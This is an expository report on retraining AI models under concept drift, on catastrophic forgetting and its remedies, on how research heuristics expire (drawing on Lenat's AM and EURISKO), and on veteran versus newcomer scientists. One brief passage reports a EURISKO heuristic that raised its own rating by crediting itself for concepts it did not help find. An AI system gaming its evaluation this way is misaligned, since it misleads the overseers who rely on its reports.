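A laboratory could retrain its model when there are signs that the model's judgment has gone stale, rather than on a schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrains. One kind of alarm triggered a retrain when the model's recent error rate passed a threshold, and another, ADWIN, when a statistical test found that the error rate had changed.

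Retraining on a fixed schedule was usually the most accurate method. After a sudden change in simulated data, models on a schedule got 70% of answers right, compared with 62% for the threshold alarm, 61% for ADWIN and 49% for models that never retrained. After a gradual change, the figures were 71%, 61%, 55% and 50%, in the same order. The threshold alarm often used up its retrains on random noise before the data had changed, and ADWIN mostly failed to detect gradual change. The alarms did slightly better when the data alternated between two states, but chance could explain the difference.

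Schedules can fail too. In some runs, the system was scheduled to retrain every 500 steps, but each retrain took 520. It couldn't start one while another was under way, so it skipped every second scheduled retrain and used only half its allowance.

In other runs, the models also made a small adjustment after every outcome, and full retraining then made little difference. A laboratory could try something similar by adding each new outcome to its model's context and training only at the scheduled updates. But Dasari used simple linear models that were given the right answer immediately after each prediction. Large neural networks may behave differently, and research outcomes often take months or years. Dasari expects such delays to make the alarms even less effective, which strengthens the case for a schedule.

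If regimes end suddenly, the best time to train may be just after a change, when the new knowledge will stay useful for longest. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) prove that spending at the maximum rate first and then stopping is optimal if and only if regimes age, meaning that the longer a regime has lasted, the less time it has left on average. Some regimes may do the opposite, so that one that has lasted five years is likely to have more time left than a new one. A laboratory might then do better to hold back part of its budget until the new regime has lasted for some time. Beytur and colleagues also assume that data from the new regime are available at once. A laboratory that has to wait for outcomes can't spend its budget usefully on the first day, whether or not its regimes age.

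### How neural networks forget

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a neural network to add one to the numbers 1 through 9. When they then trained it to add two, it abruptly lost the sums it had learned first, a problem that became known as catastrophic forgetting. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, contrasts this with an experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and forgot the old pairs only gradually.

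Retraining can erase earlier knowledge because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. For example, a network might have only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Its old task requires *w*₁ = 1 and doesn't depend on *w*₂. A new task requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 4. Training on the new task starts from *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0.

1. The network tries the new task. Its total is 1, which is 3 too low.
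2. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. Both weights have the same effect, so both rise by the same amount.
3. Training stops at *w*₁ = 2.5 and *w*₂ = 1.5, which solves the new task.
4. The network now fails the old task, which needed *w*₁ = 1.

The values *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 3 would have solved both tasks, but their error on the new task was no lower than that of the values training produced.

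Pretraining gives large language models broad general knowledge, which partly protects them from forgetting. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes an early version of this remedy, in which Hetherington trained a network on a large body of similar items before teaching it new ones in sequence. But pretrained models still forget, and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) documents this throughout the later stages of training that prepare them for use. It also cites work showing that models can lose the ability to solve problems they solved earlier in the same training run.

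### Replay, penalties and low-rank updates

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, training on both tasks at once leads to *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 3. Replay requires the laboratory to keep its old data, and training on each old example uses computing that could have gone to a new one.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), protects old knowledge without replaying it. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. As *Uncertainty modeling for fine-tuned implicit functions* (2024) sets it out, training minimises

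loss on the new task + *λ* Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²

where *θ*ᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, *θ*ᵢ\* is its value after the old task, and *λ* sets the overall strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's old predictions are to that weight. In the two-weight network, *F*₁ is positive and *F*₂ is zero, so *w*₁ stays at 1 and *w*₂ does all the moving. When Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on images of handwritten digits, EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

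Low-rank updates leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction to add to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 16 is the product of two thin tables. Training it adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service works this way, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. If the correction turns out badly, the laboratory can remove it to restore the original model. It could also keep a separate correction for each research regime.

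But the model can still forget while a low-rank correction is in use. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that neither the size nor the rank of the changes to a model's weights consistently predicted how much it forgot.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues did find something that predicted forgetting. They trained many copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. They then tested all the copies on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding. As the model got better at its new task, its scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. A model that controls a robot arm showed the same difference.

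The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small network that classified images. Reinforcement learning keeps the distance small because the model learns from its own attempts, so it becomes more likely to give good answers that it already gave sometimes. Supervised fine-tuning may pull it towards answers that are no better but less like its own. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on the small network with correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

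In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion after training Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They suggest that training on data that only roughly matches the model's current outputs could also limit forgetting, and do so more efficiently.

These were fairly small models, and most of their tasks had clear right answers. For research judgment, learning from its own attempts also has a drawback, because a model can't be rewarded for an idea it never proposes. Suppose a new regime favours a kind of experiment that the model suggests once in 10,000 proposals. If the laboratory samples 1,000 proposals, there is a 90% chance that none will be of that kind. A few worked examples and some supervised fine-tuning could introduce the idea much sooner, and reinforcement learning could follow once the model proposes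 it regularly.

### Monthly updates compared with retraining from scratch

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested whether regular updates could replace retraining from scratch. They sorted web pages into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first collection, then updated it on each of the other 113 in turn. For comparison, they trained a new model from scratch roughly every two years, using all the collections available by then.

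The best all-round method tested drew half of each month's training text from earlier months and, over the years, lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The updated model predicted web pages from past months about as well as the retrained models did, and pages from the current month slightly better. It was trained on 440 billion tokens, while the seven retrained models took 1.16 trillion between them and 2.6 times as much computing.

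The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table compares each method's perplexity on current material with that of a model trained from scratch on all the collections up to July 2024. Positive figures are worse.

| Method | PyTorch manuals | Stack Overflow answers | NumPy manuals | Mathematics answers |
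|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | −0.2% | +4.6% | +7.3% | +3.0% |
| Half of the text from earlier months | +3.3% | +6.7% | +3.9% | −0.8% |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | +12.6% | +9.1% | +3.9% | −2.5% |
| EWC | +7.1% | +7.6% | +6.8% | +0.4% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | +5.9% | +5.8% | +0.8% | −2.8% |

Replay improved performance on mathematics and on NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It hurt performance on PyTorch, an AI programming library from 2016, and on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask about current tools. Giving each month an equal share of the training text was especially bad for fast-moving subjects, because the newest month's share kept shrinking and was below 1% by the last update. EWC helped with mathematics but did little for NumPy and made the model considerably worse on PyTorch.

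Li and colleagues conclude that replay suits slowly changing subjects better than fast ones. The PyTorch result is only indirect evidence about outdated rules, though. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch, so replay may have done harm simply by leaving less room for text about PyTorch. The experiments also tested how well the models predicted text, and a model that does this well could still choose experiments badly. For a laboratory, the reduction in computing is the more useful result, because it makes frequent updates to background knowledge practical.

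### Networks that stop learning

Repeated updates can also leave a network less able to learn, without making it any better at retaining what it already knows. Researchers call this decline in learning ability loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, using a large collection of labelled photographs, and found a severe loss of plasticity. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same problem in two standard reinforcement learning methods, DQN and Rainbow. Changing the function that each unit of the network computes reduced the problem but did not stop the networks from forgetting.

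Training a new base model avoids any loss of plasticity that has built up in the old one, which is a reason to replace a model occasionally even if each update takes little compute. But this danger may be remote for most laboratories. A laboratory that updates its model every two weeks would take almost 40 years to make a thousand updates, and Li and colleagues' model without replay was still learning from new pages after a decade of monthly updates.

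### Forgetting the right rules

Most remedies for forgetting assume that the old knowledge is still correct. That assumption holds for addition, since 1 + 1 is still 2 after a network has learned 2 + 2. But old knowledge about research outcomes is often no longer correct, and the same remedies can then preserve mistakes.

Suppose one number in the student's model represents how strongly it favours collecting more emails over correcting wrong labels. A value of 3 fits the old outcomes best, and 1 fits the recent ones best. If half of the training examples are replayed old outcomes, and training minimises the average squared error, the number settles at 2. If three quarters are replayed, it settles at 2.5. More training on the same mix won't bring it down to 1, because the old outcomes still count towards the error.

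EWC can do the same without storing any old outcomes. Its penalty is largest for the weights that most affected the model's old predictions, so the rule the model relied on most in the last regime may be the hardest to unlearn. Reinforcement learning changes a preference if rewards contradict it, but otherwise tends to leave it unchanged. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) warns that keeping a model's behaviour stable can also preserve its unwanted biases, and recommends deliberately removing particular knowledge where necessary.

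Such selective forgetting is difficult because deep networks usually entangle different pieces of knowledge, making it hard to remove one without disturbing others, as *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) explains. It may be easier to edit the replayed examples. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) describes a method that updates the store of old examples after drift so that outdated ones no longer interfere with learning. Its main tests created drift by altering images, so it was clear when the old examples stopped being representative. A laboratory seldom knows this about its old experiments unless it reruns some of them.

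Whether replay should favour old or new examples depends on what the system has to remember. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) draws 80% of its replayed examples from the period before a forecasting system went into use, to favour long-term knowledge. That share would be a poor choice for a laboratory whose field had just entered a new regime.

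Old and new results conflict less if the records include the experimental conditions. A model can learn both "more emails gained six points when we trained from scratch" and "more emails gained nothing when we started from a large language model", since both can be true. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents, which would also help, but a date alone doesn't explain why the result changed. Recording the conditions would keep the old rule available if the laboratory had to train from scratch again. The laboratory would still have to decide which rules to preserve this way.

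### Signs of too much and too little forgetting

The usual measure of forgetting is the drop in a model's score on old tasks, which counts a corrected mistake as a loss. Suppose the student's group repeats 100 old comparisons between experiments, and the same option wins in 70 of them but the result is reversed in the other 30. A perfectly updated model would get all 100 right, but if the group marked it against the original results, it would seem to have forgotten 30% of what it knew. The group should score the 70 unchanged comparisons separately from the 30 reversed ones.

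Signs of too much forgetting include:

- The model gets worse at the 70 comparisons whose results haven't changed.
- It proposes experiments that the group has already run, or leaves out basic precautions such as a control group.
- Its scores fall on unrelated tests, such as general coding.
- Its answers move further from the original model's with each round of training, but its choices don't improve.

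Signs of too little forgetting include:

- The model still picks the old winner in the 30 reversed comparisons.
- A copy trained only on recent outcomes does better on the newest ones.
- It states the new rule correctly when asked, but still designs experiments according to the old one.
- Each update takes more examples than the last to produce the same change, which may also be a sign of lost plasticity.

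If a model shows both kinds of sign at once, changing the amount of replay will probably improve one and worsen the other. The group should first correct or remove the outdated examples it replays. If that fails, it should retrain a fresh base model on the outcomes it has kept.

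## Separating lasting rules from perishable ones

A laboratory that retrains its model has to decide which old rules to preserve. A rule is durable if it still works after a change of research regime, and perishable if it doesn't. If the most valuable research judgment is durable, it only has to be learned once, and faster progress would do little harm. Some rules last, but the most general ones give little help in choosing a project, and a field has too few past regimes to identify the other durable rules with confidence. Learning new rules quickly may be a better way to keep judgment from going out of date.

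### Heuristics as stored hindsight

In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Douglas Lenat (1982), a computer scientist at Stanford University, called heuristics "compiled hindsight". They are rules that would have brought researchers to their present knowledge sooner if they had known them from the start. Lenat argued that such rules can be useful in the future because how well an action suits a situation usually changes slowly, both over time and between similar situations. For example, a theorem that helped to prove one result about numbers is worth trying on the next. He accepted that this assumption is often false in detail, but thought people usually do better by acting as if it were true.

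Heuristics therefore work only under three conditions. Researchers have to be able to observe outcomes, or they can't form rules at all. The right action can't change abruptly, or the rules may never be valid. It also has to change slowly, or a rule may expire before it is worth relying on, or become worse than useless. This last condition is the expiry argument in outline. In 1982 Lenat thought the first condition was the hardest to meet, because few fields could collect data automatically. Automated laboratories would help with that, but if they also make the right action change faster, the last condition would be harder to meet.

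Lenat listed four kinds of change that force researchers to revise their heuristics: a new piece of apparatus, a new technique, a newly observed phenomenon, and the naming of a concept people had long used. The aeroplane made most rules for long-distance travel obsolete, but it strengthened the old advice to distrust printed timetables and called for new rules about flying. Because such changes come one at a time, Lenat expected a rule's usefulness to drop in sudden steps.

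### A program that outran its rules

Much of his evidence came from AM, a program he had written to explore elementary mathematics. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics for defining new concepts and finding patterns in them. Lenat counted a new concept as a success if mathematicians already had a name for it and AM found something non-trivial about it. Of the first 200 concepts, 125 met this standard, but only 29 of the next 300 did. By then AM had moved on to number theory, where it still relied on heuristics about sets, and it was defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

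Lenat then tried adding one heuristic by hand, in two versions. The specific version, which discouraged conjectures connecting prime numbers with addition, eliminated 11 of the 271 poor concepts and kept all 29 good ones. The general version, which favoured conjectures connecting a concept with the operations used to define it, eliminated 51 poor concepts but lost two good ones, raising AM's success rate from just under 10% to 11%. Lenat concluded that AM would have needed a few tens of new heuristics to keep up its original rate.

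AM's success rate fell because of what AM had discovered rather than because time had passed, which fits the expiry argument. But outdated heuristics may not be the whole explanation. AM may also have used up the easy concepts that mathematicians had already named. In *EURISKO*, Lenat gave another reason. AM worked by altering short programs written in Lisp, and because that programming language is closely related to mathematics, even blind changes often produced something meaningful. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same changes produced mostly nonsense. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, adds that AM's early promise was not borne out. AM is good evidence that a fixed set of heuristics can stop working, but weaker evidence about why.

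### Heuristics that produce heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to have heuristics work on other heuristics. A researcher follows the current rules until discoveries become rare, then looks for better ones. When those also become hard to find, the researcher looks for a new way to represent the subject. Lenat expected the rules that govern this cycle to change very slowly.

Lenat built this idea into EURISKO, AM's successor. One of its heuristics was to make specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. When EURISKO applied this heuristic to itself, it produced 298 variants. Two were potentially useful, five were harmful, and the rest either did the same as the original or would almost never apply. Lenat restarted the program with four of the new heuristics EURISKO had rated most highly. This time it produced 39 variants, two of them useful, so the useful share rose from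 under 1% to about 5%.

EURISKO's ratings could also be misleading. One new heuristic did no useful work, but its rating kept rising because it looked for highly rated concepts and added its own name to the list of heuristics credited with them. Lenat checked the program's results about every 12 hours and deleted bad heuristics by hand. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* reports that learning new heuristics was much harder than it had first seemed.

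### General principles and domain-specific taste

Sourbut makes a similar distinction between principles of exploration, which transfer between fields, and taste, which is specific to a field. The principles include being playful and open-minded and planning for novelty, while taste includes knowing what would count as novel in a particular field. He observes that experts who contribute to other fields almost always gain some familiarity with them first.

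Famous advice about research mostly concerns the transferable part. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya recommended that anyone stuck on a problem first try a simpler related one. Lenat admired Pólya but found that such maxims mainly explain discoveries afterwards and give very little guidance to someone facing a new problem. There are too many simpler problems to try, and choosing among them takes knowledge of the field. In a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming urged scientists to work on important problems, and said that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. That advice still holds, but new tools change which problems anyone can attack.

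It would help if researchers could feel which of their intuitions still held. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposing schools of thought about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that trustworthy intuition requires an environment predictable enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice and feedback for the expert to learn them. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions when they judge whether a building will collapse. People who predict the prices of individual shares don't, because any reliable public cue would already have changed the price.

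A fast-moving field may have reliable cues at any given moment, yet those cues may change before anyone has seen enough outcomes to learn them. Researchers may not notice that this has happened. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, so a veteran's certainty about a rule is little evidence that it will last. They also note that professionals can be skilled at one part of their work and unskilled at another, especially when feedback on long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. Researchers' intuitions about experiments therefore deserve more trust than their intuitions about which problems will matter in ten years.

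### Testing rules on a regime left out

A research group can look for lasting rules by checking whether rules that worked in some past regimes also worked in another. Suppose the email-sorting group has records from four regimes: training models from scratch, adapting ready-made networks, prompting large language models, and directing AI agents.

1. Set the boundaries between regimes by outside events, such as the release of a new kind of tool, before checking which rules failed.
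2. Leave one regime out. In the records of the other three, find the rules that led to better choices in each.
3. Check whether those rules also led to better choices in the regime left out.
4. Repeat the test with each of the other regimes left out, and keep the rules that pass every time.

This test identifies which rules are worth keeping, whereas a time-split test measures how much accuracy a whole body of judgment loses. For example, "try a larger dataset first" would fail once the group began building on large language models, while "keep test emails out of the training data" would probably pass, because the reason for it doesn't depend on the current tools.

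EURISKO went through something like this test by accident. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The organisers then changed the rules. Lenat reports that many of EURISKO's best designs and specific design rules became illegal or useless, while most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One of these was to choose a nearly extreme design, but not the most extreme one. It helped EURISKO quickly design a ship with almost no defences, which was a key part of the fleet that won in 1982.

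This is weak evidence that general rules last longer. Lenat doesn't say how many rules survived, and he had been deleting the ones he thought were poor. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. The evidence also comes from a single change of conditions within one game.

The number of regimes limits the test more than the number of outcomes. A thousand more projects from the same regime would show more precisely what worked under those conditions, but not what will work under others. If a worthless rule has an even chance of seeming to help in any one regime, it has a one in sixteen chance of seeming to help in all four. A group that tested 40 worthless rules would expect to keep two or three. Even a sound rule that held in all four regimes could fail in up to 53% of future ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that figure below 10%, the rule would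 have to hold in 29 regimes in a row.

No laboratory has records of 29 regimes. A laboratory could borrow records from neighbouring fields, but only to test rules general enough to apply there. Automation may help, since a field that changes regime ten times as often provides ten times as many tests per decade. Lasting rules would then be easier to recognise, though the others would expire sooner.

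Hindsight can make the results look better than they are. If the group draws a boundary wherever many of its rules failed, the rules that happened to survive will look durable because of where the boundary was drawn. Leaving out a regime from the middle of the record also lets later knowledge influence the choice of rules. Only leaving out the most recent regime gives a fair test of forecasting, and that provides just one test. As in the earlier tests, the group should also take its rules from dated notes and guard against leakage from a language model's training text.

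A rule can also stay right while applying to fewer decisions. "Try a larger dataset first when training from scratch" is still true, but a group that never trains from scratch has no use for it. Groups should therefore record how often each rule is right and how many of their decisions it applies to.

### What generality costs

Suppose that 10% of projects succeed when a laboratory chooses them blindly. A durable rule raises this to 13% and never expires. A fresh perishable rule raises it to 25%, but its advantage over blind choice halves every *h* years. After *t* years, its success rate in per cent is

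10 + 15 × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The perishable rule falls below the durable rule when 15 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) drops to 3, after *h* × log₂ 5, or about 2.3 half-lives. That is 11.6 years if *h* is five years, but only 1.2 years if *h* is six months. Until then, a laboratory that used only durable rules would do worse. In its first hundred projects, it would have about 13 successes, while a laboratory with a fresh rule could have up to 25.

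The calculation assumes that an outdated rule becomes no worse than guessing, but Lenat gives examples of rules that do harm outside their proper range. Drawing a diagram is a good way to test a conjecture in geometry, but it often misleads in topology, because people draw only well-behaved shapes. If the perishable rule's success rate fell toward 5% instead of 10%, it would drop below the durable rule's after 1.3 half-lives, or about eight months when *h* is six months.

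Small advantages are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of showing that the durable rule's 13% is better than 10%, at the usual significance level, a laboratory would need about 840 outcomes. For a rule that stayed at 25%, it would need about 40. A laboratory that finishes 20 projects a year would therefore take 42 years to confirm the durable rule and two years to confirm the perishable one. But if *h* is six months, the perishable rule would have lost most of its advantage by then. The laboratory could learn the durable rule from other people's records, including old ones, since the age of the records is assumed not to matter.

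Some rules lose more power than others when they are made more general. Lenat thought that a more specialised rule is typically more powerful over a narrower range, though he offered this as a metaphor rather than a law. Few of EURISKO's most general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, ever produced a useful result, which fits this view. But when Lenat and two colleagues, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe, analysed AM's 243 heuristics, they found that most of the more general versions were just as powerful as the specific rules beneath them. They were able to replace the whole set with fewer than fifty. A laboratory should therefore compare each specialised rule with a simpler, more general version before it accepts the greater risk that the specialised rule will go out of date.

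### Stable criteria and shifting thresholds

Research judgment might also last if what makes a project good stays the same and only the standard rises. Suppose a laboratory scores proposals on nine features and accepts those above 70 out of 100. If competition raises the threshold to 80, the old scores still rank proposals correctly, and the laboratory has to relearn only one number. If the importance of the features changes, it has to relearn how to weight them, which requires outcomes from more projects.

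Two of the studies described earlier fit the more hopeful case. In management research, a model trained on older publication records mainly overestimated how many studies would reach the top journals, as one would expect if only the bar had risen. The Duke researchers weighted their rating criteria about the same way on two occasions, but these were usually only about three weeks apart. Neither study was designed to compare judgment before and after a change of regime, when the importance of the features is most likely to change.

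EURISKO's two fleets show how large such a change can be. Most ships in the 1981 fleet were slow and heavily armoured, while most in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. Changing the cut-off on a score that rewarded armour would not have produced the second fleet. The existing studies therefore make it plausible that criteria are stable within a regime, but they don't show that they still hold after it ends.

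Criteria can also seem more stable than they are because their names stay the same. Reviewers may always value originality, but an idea that was original in 2020 could be routine by 2026. A model that learned to associate originality with particular methods would need updating even if every reviewer still valued originality as much as before.

### A general skill at learning new taste

Even if most field-specific taste expires, a person or AI system may keep the ability to acquire more. Psychologists distinguish routine expertise, or efficiency at familiar tasks, from adaptive expertise, which includes working out new procedures for unfamiliar ones. Adaptive expertise is more valuable when rules expire quickly. The table uses the same perishable rule as before and shows its success rate when a laboratory first uses it, by the rule's age at that point.

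| Age of the rule at first use | Success rate if *h* is 5 years | Success rate if *h* is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| New | 25% | 25% |
| 3 months | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| 1 year | 23.1% | 13.8% |
| 2 years | 21.4% | 10.9% |

Learning the rule in three months instead of a year adds 1.4 percentage points in the slower field and almost 7 in the faster one. In the faster field, a laboratory that takes two years to learn the rule would have done better with the durable rule's 13%.

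A skilled learner needs fewer outcomes but still has to wait for the first ones. For judgment about which problems to choose, that wait alone may exceed 2.3 half-lives. Learners can shorten the wait by asking experts who have already seen the relevant outcomes, provided the experts' judgment is still current.

EURISKO's improved yield suggests, but doesn't prove, that such a skill transfers. Lenat ran the program again on the same task, so its new heuristics may have contained hindsight about that task rather than a better general way of learning. A more informative test would give a system the records of a regime it had never seen, one outcome at a time, and count how many outcomes it needed before its choices beat those of the durable rule. If the count fell from one unfamiliar regime to the next, the system would be getting better at acquiring taste.

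## Deciding whether newcomers or veterans should choose the problems

An organisation that can't tell which of its rules will last will usually do better to combine the judgment of newcomers and veterans than to rely on one group. Recently trained researchers know the current methods, while veterans have seen more projects succeed and fail, though many of those projects took place under conditions that no longer hold. There is little evidence for leaving the choice of problems to newcomers, even if judgment expires quickly. Veterans rely on slightly older work, but the main studies of ageing scientists don't show that they choose worse problems when a field speeds up.

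### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins less because its opponents are persuaded than because they die and a new generation grows up with it. In 1978, Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested this claim, now called Planck's principle, on the reception of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They found that age was only a minor factor in whether scientists accepted evolution. Older geologists even adopted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. But a veteran who is good at accepting a theory once the evidence is in might still be poor at deciding what to study before there is any.

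Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for Planck's effect in ordinary research. They argue that scientists have little choice but to accept a real revolution, but that in calmer times a leading figure may have more influence over which ideas others pursue. Among about 13,000 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They defined a small subfield around each of a scientist's recent papers, using keywords, titles and abstracts to find articles on similar topics. They then compared 3,076 subfields whose elite scientist had died with 31,142 similar ones whose elite scientist was still alive.

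After a star's death, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. The additional papers came mainly from scientists in other fields, drew on different earlier work, and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

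This is good evidence that stars influence which problems other people choose. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the stars, who don't seem to have relied mainly on controlling grants or journals. Gatekeeping mattered more after a star's death, when fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. The results are weaker evidence about age, because the outsiders were new to the subfield but not necessarily young. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are huge.

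### Older references and newer ideas

*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) searched the text of 20 million biomedical papers for terms that became popular, such as "polymerase chain reaction", a method of copying DNA, and checked who had used them early. Younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, although the very newest scientists were an exception, according to BioEd Online. The papers most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author, who in biomedicine usually does the experiments, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory.

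The method measures willingness to try new ideas better than it measures taste. It counts only terms that caught on, so a researcher who tried every new idea would score well even if they couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones.

Veterans also cite older work. In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) followed 1.1 million researchers who had each published at least ten papers over at least twenty years. The average age of the works they cited rose from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career, or about one month per year. If a scientist stopped reading after the first paper, the references would age by twelve months per year, so the typical veteran falls behind at about a twelfth of that speed.

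References aged fastest in mathematics, which Cui and colleagues attribute to how little its methods of proof change. An older reference list is therefore a poor sign of outdated judgment, because the old work may still be useful. Cui and colleagues also found that veterans increasingly criticised other people's work, especially that of younger authors. But they counted every citation that compared or contrasted two works as critical, even though such comparisons need not be hostile. Fields with more veterans took up fewer new topics, and the workforce usually aged before the slowdown, but the researchers say they cannot identify the cause.

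In *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, Milojević (2012) found that senior authors cited more old foundational works but did not generally fall behind their junior colleagues. Productive researchers and those with many collaborators cited newer work, whatever their age. Milojević cautions that older scientists who had moved to less prominent journals may behave differently.

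Most of these studies count years since a person's first publication, which mixes ageing with time in research. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras and colleagues, 2008) used real ages and found that the literature professors cited grew steadily older from age 41. But people of different ages also differ in when they trained and how long they have worked on the same topics.

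Some evidence suggests that researchers fall behind because of time spent in one place rather than age. In Cui and colleagues' data, researchers who changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger co-authors cited newer work than their peers did. But these changes may not have kept them current, since people already curious about new work may be more likely to make them.

### Whether veterans do less disruptive work

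In May 2026, *Science* published a larger analysis, *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, by Cui, Lin and colleagues, which covered 12.5 million scientists. It distinguished novelty, which means linking earlier work in new combinations, from disruption, which means replacing established ideas (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). Scientists' work became more novel and less disruptive over their careers.

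The disruption index, *D*, sorts later papers into three groups. Let *n*₁ be the number that cite a paper without its references, *n*₂ the number that cite both, and *n*₃ the number that cite only the references. Then

*D* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

A disruption index near 1 means later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that this pattern may reflect citing habits and have nothing to do with new ideas. A paper can score 0.33 when only three later papers count toward its score. In the *Science* paper's data for 2010, 57.5% of Iraq's papers and 56% of Nigeria's had positive scores, compared with 26.9% of China's, although scientists in all three countries had almost the same average career age.

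Those figures are a good reason not to use this index to compare countries. The decline over a career is harder to dismiss, because *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that several related citation measures also fall with career age. It too questions whether the disruption index identifies work that changes a field's direction.

The *Science* paper also used a change in the law as a natural experiment. After 1994, American universities could no longer force professors to retire, and American papers began to cite older work relative to British ones. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. In a separate database, they found almost no gap between the two countries from 1995 to 2024.

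The evidence on peer review is more useful for separating gatekeeping from personal taste. According to Pittwire (2026), researchers compared preprints with their published versions and found that older reviewers pushed authors towards older references. The authors had already chosen what to cite in the preprints, so reviewers probably caused at least some of the change.

### Who is left after twenty years

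A comparison of young and old scientists is misleading if the weaker ones leave early. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023) studied 5.6 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2009. When they compared all scientists at each career stage, citations per paper rose and then fell. When they compared each scientist's papers only with that person's own papers from other stages, citations fell throughout. The early rise had come largely from less successful scientists dropping out. Papers by the youngest first authors received 19 more citations than those by the oldest, and the gap for last authors was 14.

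The typical veteran may therefore do less influential work than they did when young, but still do better than the typical newcomer. Yu and colleagues conclude that funders who shift money to younger researchers reach people at their most creative, but also support more people of lower ability.

A scientist's best work can still come late when their average is falling. Sinatra and colleagues reported in 2016 that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers they published, and found the same pattern in several other fields. If a scientist writes two papers a year for ten years and four a year for the next twenty, 80 of the 100 papers come after the first ten years, so the most-cited paper has an 80% chance of coming then too. But Sinatra and colleagues studied only physicists who had published regularly for at least twenty years, so they left out anyone whose judgment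 had gone stale and who had given up.

In *Age and the Impact of Innovations*, Clancy explains how the average quality of a scientist's papers can fall while the best ones hold up. Until the middle of their careers, scientists keep producing about as many strong papers, but they also put their names to many weaker ones. After about 25 years, both their output and the citations to their best papers drop sharply.

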